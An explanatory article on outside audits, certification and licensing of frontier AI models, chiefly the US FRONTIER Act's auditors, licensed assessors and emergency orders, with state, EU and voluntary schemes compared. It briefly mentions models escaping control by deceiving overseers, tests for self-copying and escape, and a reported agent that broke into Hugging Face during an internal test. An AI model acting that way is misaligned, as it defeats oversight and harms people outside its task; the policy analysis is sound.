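# Third-party certification and licensing of frontier AI models: whether they reduce safety risks and whether they entrench established firms

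## What audits, certificates and licences for AI models are

In third-party certification and licensing of AI models, someone other than the company that built a model examines the model or the company, and a bad result may have consequences for the company. In the mildest schemes, an outside laboratory runs a few tests at the developer's invitation. In the strictest, a developer needs a government's permission to release a model, or even to begin training it. Governments, companies and researchers have argued over such schemes since 2023, mostly as they would apply to a small class of systems called frontier models.

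### Frontier models and the risks at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The most common kind, the large language model, learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word across a very large body of text. The same trained model can then translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes three stages in making a frontier model. First, the developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips. Next, it trains the model on them, starting from random parameter values. Finally, it deploys the model, either through a website or interface that it controls or by publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models. A model whose parameters are published this way is called an open-weight model.

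Few firms can afford to build the most advanced AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among those that can. Such models already cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Running a finished model costs far less than building it, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) as an example of a threshold.

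The schemes aim to prevent harms on the scale of a public disaster. The white paper's examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a model that escapes human control by deceiving the people in charge of it. The white paper counts a capability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what a person could do without the model. When it came out, its contributors did not think any model in use had such capabilities, but they wanted rules for models that could have them, because nobody can reliably tell before training which ones will.

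### From evaluation to licence

People who write about outside checks on AI models do not agree on what to call them. Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties organisation, that "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" are often used interchangeably. Even red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave, can serve different purposes. Some teams use it to discover unforeseen harms, which requires a broad mix of testers with few restrictions. Others use it to test a particular safeguard, for which a few specialists and a fixed protocol may work better. A reader told only that a company "red-teamed" its model does not know which kind of test it ran.

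Five terms need to stay apart here, and a restaurant offers a parallel for each.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model a set of computer systems with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks into. The restaurant equivalent is a laboratory swab from the chicken, which gives a result for one dish on one day. Anderljung and colleagues separate tests for dangerous capabilities from tests for controllability, which is how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. They expected controllability to be harder to test.

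A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which is its written set of rules for measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests and switched on the safeguards it promised. In the restaurant example, an inspector compares the fridge log with the owner's own hygiene plan. If the plan allows a warm fridge, the restaurant can still pass.

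In an *adequacy assessment*, the assessor judges whether the developer's framework, if followed, keeps risk acceptably low. Similarly, a food inspector might judge whether the fridge temperature set in a hygiene plan is low enough. Checking records is not enough for this, because the assessor needs a view of how the harm could come about, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test result can settle.

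*Certification* is an assessor's formal statement that a model or developer meets a stated standard. Its value depends on the standard and the assessor, and where it is voluntary, developers can release models without it. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification was useful for spreading good practice and building a profession of competent assessors, but probably insufficient for frontier models.

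A *licence* is government permission to do something that is illegal without it, and the government can refuse or withdraw it. Without requiring licences, a government can still give a supervisory authority the power to inspect developers, publish the names of offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. That authority acts after a breach. Under a licence, the developer has to prove that it meets the standard before it goes ahead, and any delay costs it money.

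Any of these checks can be more or less independent. Bogen describes a range from a company assessing itself, through a credible outsider with little stake in the result, to investigators whom the company can neither steer nor silence. The one real advantage of self-assessment is that people inside the company can see everything. Outsiders have less to lose from bad news, but they may not be able to see as much.

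### Two licences that are easy to confuse

"Licensing AI" may mean that the developer needs a licence or that the assessor does, and public argument about AI often confuses the two. Similarly, a driver needs a licence to drive, and in many places a garage needs the state's authorisation to carry out yearly safety inspections.

When a developer needs the licence, a government agency decides whether that developer may build or deploy a model. A licence to deploy works like the rule that a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. A licence to develop applies earlier, and Anderljung and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting one as well: thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers use models internally or try them on small groups long before the public sees them. They pointed to experimental aircraft in the United States, which need a special certificate even for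 research flights, and to the federal programme that registers and inspects laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens. Smith imagined Microsoft needing one licence for its data centre, and OpenAI needing a second to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers.

When the assessor needs the licence, the government decides who is fit to judge developers and leaves the judging to them. A private assessor with a government licence is called an independent verification organization (IVO). The developer might not need anyone's permission, but it might hire an IVO because the law requires a report or because a certificate brings a legal or commercial advantage. An objection to one kind of licence may not apply to the other at all. The fear that officials will delay a new model for years is about the developer's licence. Critics also fear that assessors will be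 lenient with the clients who pay them, and this concern is strongest where private assessors do the judging.

### Why anyone would want an outside check

One of economists' two standard reasons for not leaving safety to the seller and the buyer is *information asymmetry*, which means that the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. A developer knows how it trained its model, what went wrong in testing and which problems it chose not to fix. A hospital or a bank that buys access sees a demonstration and a price. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and the careful developer bears a cost that its rival avoids. A trustworthy certificate helps both the buyer and the careful seller. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise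 that the company lacks.

The other reason is *external harm*, damage that falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $5 billion of damage to strangers, so the safeguard prevents $50 million of damage on average, five times its cost. But if customers would pay only $2 million more for the safer model, and the developer does not expect to pay for the accident, the developer loses $8 million by installing the safeguard.

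A certificate can inform buyers about a model's safety without solving this second problem, because a fully informed customer may still not want to pay for the safety of strangers. Most of the severe risks are not specific to the customer. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets, for example, is no more likely than anyone else to catch an engineered disease. I think this is the strongest economic argument for making outside checks compulsory, and it also explains why customer demand for certificates cannot be expected to be enough.

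Courts could in principle make developers pay for harm they cause, but no firm can pay more than it owns, and compensation cannot reverse harms such as an epidemic. Smith traces much of the support for licensing to this worry about rules that take effect only after harm has happened.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a United States Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape, and audits by experts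 independent of both the company and the agency. He did not say who would authorise those experts.

Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and for an agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them. Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. IBM wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly where the danger to people was greatest, rather than the technology itself.

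That disagreement is still central to the debate. Anderljung and colleagues, writing the same year, gave three reasons why rules about how models are used would leave gaps. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so the developer may not know what it is releasing. Second, safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding ways round them. Third, models spread. Within about a week of Meta's limited release of its first LLaMA model to researchers, users had posted the parameters on several websites. A regulator that oversees only places such as hospitals and power stations will not detect a criminal using a downloaded copy.

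Their own plan has three parts. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety *standards* and keep revising them. Regulators would gain *visibility* through disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection. To secure *compliance*, the plan would start with voluntary certification, then give an authority the power to punish violations, and require a licence for the riskiest activities.

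The white paper also raises several objections to its own proposals. It warns that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that heavy regulation could hold back safety research along with other work. It adds that a regulator with too little expertise is prone to regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the regulated firms, and that even an expert regulator can add to the power of incumbents.

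On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced an outline for a law with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Blumenthal's office made a licence depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and let the body audit applicants. It covered "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The senators went further than Altman, who had told the Senate in May that he did not want licences for what models could do at the time, when GPT-4 was his company's newest model. By 2026, state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and the industry had all made proposals for outside assessment in the United States.

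### Two objections and a reply

Critics doubt that an assessor can identify a model's important risks. Developers keep their training data, parameters and much of their internal testing secret, so an outsider may see only what the company chooses to show. Even full access would not reveal how millions of people will use a model, or what it will be able to do once they connect it to new tools. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Users discovered after release that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step, and years after GPT-3's launch, one user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction. Critics therefore worry that a certificate issued before release may reassure the public about risks that nobody has yet discovered.

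Other critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, fear that licensing would reduce competition. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and months of waiting over far more revenue than newcomers can. Large companies also employ the experts whose advice the regulator needs. Smith, who favours licensing, concedes that overbroad rules could entrench a few powerful firms. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Cory Booker called the concentration of the technology industry "really terrifying". Altman replied that only a relatively small number of companies would be able to build the leading models, and that having fewer of them to watch had benefits as well as dangers.

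Defenders of outside checks say that an audit puts a developer's conduct on record and gives someone outside the company a reason to ask questions, while a licence gives the developer something to lose. They say these checks were never meant to prove that a model is safe. They also propose checking models after release for risks that appear in use. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a light reassessment about every three months, with the legal and technical means to withdraw a model at short notice. Defenders say the damage to competition depends on how legislators write the rules. A high threshold would exempt small companies and most researchers, public subsidies could help smaller developers with the cost of compliance, and waiting periods could keep officials from moving straight into jobs at the firms they had regulated.

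## How a certification or licensing scheme works, step by step

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would combine most of these checks in one scheme. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay an outsider each year to check that they follow it. The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. If a model threatened an imminent catastrophe, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to stop training it, using it or offering it to others.

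Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Under the July text (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the assessor holds the licence, and a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. Trahan has since published a revised version, so details may change, but the July text shows how the parts of such a scheme work together.

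### The framework and the yearly audit

A large developer would have one year from the bill's enactment to publish its framework. The framework must set out the thresholds at which the developer would treat a capability as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the developer protects the model's parameters from theft and responds to serious incidents. The developer writes the framework itself, but a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements by regulation.

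The scheme depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act limits this to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. If a model helped swindlers take $2,000 each from a million people in unconnected frauds, the $2 billion loss would probably fall outside the definition because no single incident was large enough.

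Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor needs experience with the safety of frontier models but does not need a government licence. It can see records and systems and talk to staff. Its report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework, describe any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

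Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every model for biological-weapons knowledge before release, but releases one and tests it the following week. The auditor compares the dates and reports the breach. Because the bill requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, the government can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If the developer had instead committed to test within a month after release, the same conduct would pass the audit, provided the official minimum requirements allowed it.

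A developer therefore has a reason to promise little. The minimum requirements limit how little it can promise, and the very largest developers face another limit because the IVO judges the framework itself.

Developers would have to report some information to the government without waiting for an audit. A developer that learned of a critical safety incident, such as theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model, would have 72 hours to report it to the Under Secretary. Large developers would also have to send in a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

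### The licensed assessor

An organisation that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan names the benchmarks, measurements and methods the applicant would use to judge a developer, and explains how the applicant would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

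Congress would thus avoid writing technical tests into law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this one of the bill's main strengths, since capabilities and good practice both change quickly. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, similarly argues that the law fixes one public standard, competing assessors improve their methods for meeting it, and the government can revoke the licence of an assessor whose work fails in practice. The risk is that two assessors may apply the same standard to the same model and disagree. The bill does not settle which method is right, so the quality of the scheme depends heavily on the officials who read the plans.

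Once hired, the IVO continuously assesses the framework and the developer's governance, monitoring and existing safeguards, including those for models that only employees use. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot delay bad news or have it softened before the government reads it.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it will do about any recommended corrections. The IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By the thirtieth day, the developer must pass that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report. If the IVO learns between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because the model has shown a new capability, it has seven days to file a supplementary report. The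 Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to repeat a finding or check whether a correction has worked.

Suppose the IVO concludes that a determined criminal group could steal the model's parameters, and it recommends six months of security work. The developer answers, truthfully, that it will finish the work in two years. The IVO states that this is inadequate, and the public reads a redacted summary. The FRONTIER Act penalizes a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, fails to submit a response or misrepresents something in its report to the government. The July text contains no penalty for failing to make a recommended correction. Regulations might add one, because the Under Secretary must write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action". Without such rules, the only explicit power over the model itself is the emergency order,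 which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

Even Fathom, which welcomed the bill, named this as a priority for improvement, because it wanted the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe was near. The lack of such tools is serious because most safety problems worth finding are not emergencies when an assessor finds them. An aircraft inspector, by comparison, can ground a plane for a worn part before the engine shows signs of trouble.

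The assessments would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity gets its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed at once, developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire an IVO. The emergency power has no such delay, so the Secretary might have to use it during that period without any IVO's findings.

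### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

The IVO's central task is to judge whether a developer achieves what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

The most natural way to make this precise is an expected value, which is the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Write *B* for the expected benefits of the model and *R* for the expected catastrophic harm that remains once the safeguards are on. The safeguards are adequate when

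*B* > *R*.

The first difficulty is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage. The expected damage equals the benefits when the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent. An assessor who puts the chance at 1 percent expects $5 billion of damage and passes the model, while one who puts it at 10 percent expects $50 billion and fails the model. Neither has a record of past cases, as an insurer has for house fires. An evaluation can show that a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but not how many novices want to make a weapon, how many would have given up without the model, or how many the police would catch.

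Under a cost-benefit test, a model with large enough benefits could also pass despite causing many deaths. In recent years the US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at roughly $13 million when weighing the costs of safety rules, which would put 50 deaths at $650 million. A model expected to produce $10 billion of benefits would then pass even if it were certain to cause an incident that killed 50 people. Few people would call such a model acceptable, and an IVO would presumably refuse to, but it would have to justify its refusal on grounds other than the cost-benefit comparison.

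The test also compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer can pass it without taking cheap precautions. The safeguard imagined earlier cost $10 million and prevented $50 million of expected damage. If the remaining risk is $100 million without it and $50 million with it, and the model's benefits are $2 billion, the benefits outweigh the risk either way, so a developer could leave the safeguard out and still pass. An older rule from American negligence law would require the safeguard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

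The text also leaves unclear which benefits count. If a rival already sells a model that is almost as good, the new model's added benefit is small, even if its total benefit is large. The test also doesn't distinguish between benefits to paying customers and risks to other people. Someone who interprets "benefits" broadly could pass nearly any commercially successful model.

There is still a good reason to include benefits in the test. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, and a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would forbid almost any powerful tool. Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they have clinical trials that measure both in the same patients. An IVO would have to weigh a forecast of sales and usefulness against a forecast of events that have never happened. Regulations could make this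 easier, for instance by requiring every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, or by setting a maximum acceptable chance of mass death that applies regardless of commercial benefit. The bill would allow such rules because it directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments.

### From a warning to a suspension

If an IVO decides that gaps in a model's safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, including against smaller frontier developers that have no IVO.

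The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe some years from now, because the risk itself is already present. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add a further limit, and a court would probably have to decide.

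The first order is provisional. The Secretary can issue it on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without either if the danger is too urgent. The order can suspend all use of the model or only part, such as one feature, use by one group of customers or internal use in cybersecurity research. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer cannot avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

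Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing. If it applies on 5 March, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 4 April. At the hearing, the department must show adequate evidence for the order. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may preside, so the department that issued the order also judges the first challenge to it. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, by 11 April at the latest, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. No provisional order can last more than 45 days.

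A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary issues the order on 8 April, it lasts 90 days, until 7 July. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. The Secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed.

The developer can ask a court to review the evidence only after a final order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., has sole jurisdiction, must set a schedule within ten days of the filing, and can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the review unless the court suspends it. A developer whose model earns $30 million a day could therefore lose more than $1 billion before any judge looked at the evidence. But if a judge had to hear the case first, the hearing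 might take weeks when the government expects the danger within days.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, again counted daily. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. An order cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The bill would also limit the government. Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. If an official informally told a developer to hold back a model for that reason, the developer could ignore the instruction or sue over it.

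### Where the bill stands

The scheme began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The House referred the separate FRONTIER bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and also to its Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined package in December.

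The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which changed the bill's prospects. That month Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would override only less strict state laws, require more incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

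The revised bill was out by 4 December. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block a dangerous model, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. The new version would need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted measures that might hinder the industry, or enough votes to override his veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

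### State, European and voluntary schemes

Several American states have acted while Congress debates. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide whether an outsider checks it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028.

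The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets of the clause. The federal audit could then have replaced Illinois's audit requirement before the first Illinois audit took place. The revised bill would leave stricter state laws in force.

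Two other California bills deal with assessors. SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to apply, and a certificate would have helped them defend against certain lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, required AI auditors to enrol on a public state register and follow rules of conduct, but did not oblige any developer to hire one.

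The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, signatories should also generally bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model shown to be no riskier than one already assessed. The Commission can order safeguards when its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that affects the Union as a whole. This power covers cases where an assessor finds a serious weakness but no emergency, which the American bill handles badly.

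In September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, the White House body that follows up on AI safety, later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors.

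| Scheme | What is checked | By whom | When | What is published | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (July text) | Whether the developer followed its framework | Third party without a licence | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (July text) | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Licensed IVO | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Summary and redacted report | Recommended corrections; referral for an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
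| California SB 53 | Duties to publish and follow a framework and report incidents | State authorities; no compulsory outside audit | Since January 2026 | Framework and a report on each new model | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties | State office; no compulsory outside audit | From January 2027 | Framework and model reports | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
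| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | Whether a model meets a private certifier's standards | Body designated by the Attorney General | When a developer applies, then during certification | Certifier reports yearly to state officials | Loss of the certificate and its legal advantage |
| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Auditors' enrolment and conduct | State agency | Before an auditor takes on covered work | Register of auditors | Action against the auditor, not the developer |
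| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluations, safeguards, security and incident reports | Developer, then the AI Office or its experts | Before and after release; Commission fines possible since August 2026 | Summary of training data; most safety documents stay with officials | Fine of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| White House Accord | Safety of the signatories' models | Internal and external auditors | External auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |

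Most of these schemes punish breaches of duty. The American bill's emergency order and the EU's recall power instead target the model itself, and both normally apply after a developer has decided to go ahead.

### A licence to release a model

Under a true licence, a developer must wait for the responsible agency's approval before releasing a model. If the agency is short of staff and does not act, the model stays off the market. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company can publish the required report and release its model on the day it is finished, even if the agency does nothing.

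The July bill contains a registration rule that resembles a licence requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers matters such as the developer's name, address, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary cannot reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

Hashim and colleagues write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with IVOs doing the testing. The bill would therefore license both the assessor and the release. They contrast it with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, which would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably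 dangerous, though most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed mandatory government review of models. Such a review works as a licence only if the developer must wait for a favourable result before releasing the model. A law could instead require the developer to hand over the model for 30 days and then allow the release, whatever the reviewers found. The government would learn a good deal from the review, but it would need a separate power to stop the release.

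Requiring approval before release has an obvious advantage over issuing an order afterwards when a model becomes dangerous as soon as criminals get hold of it, especially if it is an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. The weakness is that the agency must decide when it knows least about how people will use the model.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

A law requiring a licence to release a model would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule requiring official permission before publishing. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether courts treat releasing a model as publishing.

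Opponents of licensing can point to the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

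Supporters can answer that nobody reads a model's billions of parameters to learn what its developer thinks. Courts have also let the government regulate what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any message in it. The free-speech claim is probably stronger for a developer that publishes an open-weight model than for one that sells access through its website, since the first distributes a file that others can study.

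Requiring a licence to release a model can be lawful even if the release is speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must act within a short deadline and carry the burden of proof, and that a court must rule promptly. A review of AI models that could last months at an official's discretion would fit poorly with those requirements. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order might also conflict with them, because it generally prevents a judge from reviewing the evidence for up to 45 days, although the bill lets courts hear constitutional claims from the start.

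If courts treat a model as an ordinary dangerous product, the government has much more freedom. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a dangerous mining operation at once and give the owner a hearing afterwards.

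## Who is covered and who is not

Legislators have to decide which frontier models a law covers, often before anyone knows what those models can do. They therefore use criteria they can measure early, usually the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or its spending on AI. These criteria are only indirect measures of danger, so any threshold based on them will miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones.

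### Where the bills draw the line

The FRONTIER Act uses all three measures. Under the July text from the House of Representatives, any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Every frontier developer, however small, must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the time it releases the model. A developer must also publish a framework and hire an auditor each year if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it must hire an IVO as well. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in this top tier.

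The June discussion draft had used a revenue threshold, placing its main duties on developers with more than $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* called this the "Ilya loophole", because a well-funded lab with no revenue could train frontier models without having those duties. The name presumably refers to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose next company, Safe Superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything.

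The July bill closes the loophole for the basic duties but not for the audits. A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a lab that spends $12 billion in three years and earns $40 million needs neither an auditor nor an IVO. Revenue shows fairly well whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor guide to danger because thieves can steal a model from a company that has no customers.

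The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, would probably not have covered the kind of incident that preceded it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems operators offer to others. The break-in began during an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released.

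Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would cover many more companies. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define "AI company". A bank that trains its own fraud detector, for example, could not tell whether it needed a charter.

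The EU AI Act's computing threshold is ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing such risk because of its capabilities (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold but below the FRONTIER Act's.

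| Scheme | What brings a developer or model in | An example that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Training above 10^26 operations | A smaller model with a dangerous specialised skill |
| FRONTIER Act, framework and yearly audit | Also more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months | A rich lab with almost no revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Also more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months | A developer that spent $15 billion and earned $4 billion |
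| California SB 53, framework | Training above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million annual revenue | A well-funded lab before its first successful product |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others | A smaller model that the Commission has not noticed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing for training and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | A model in internal use only |

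Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) gives the Californian figures.

### A threshold that can only rise

A major advantage of using computing power as the measure is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that a computing threshold would affect very few companies. He expected only 5 to 10 worldwide to need attention, each with one or two of the largest training runs a year.

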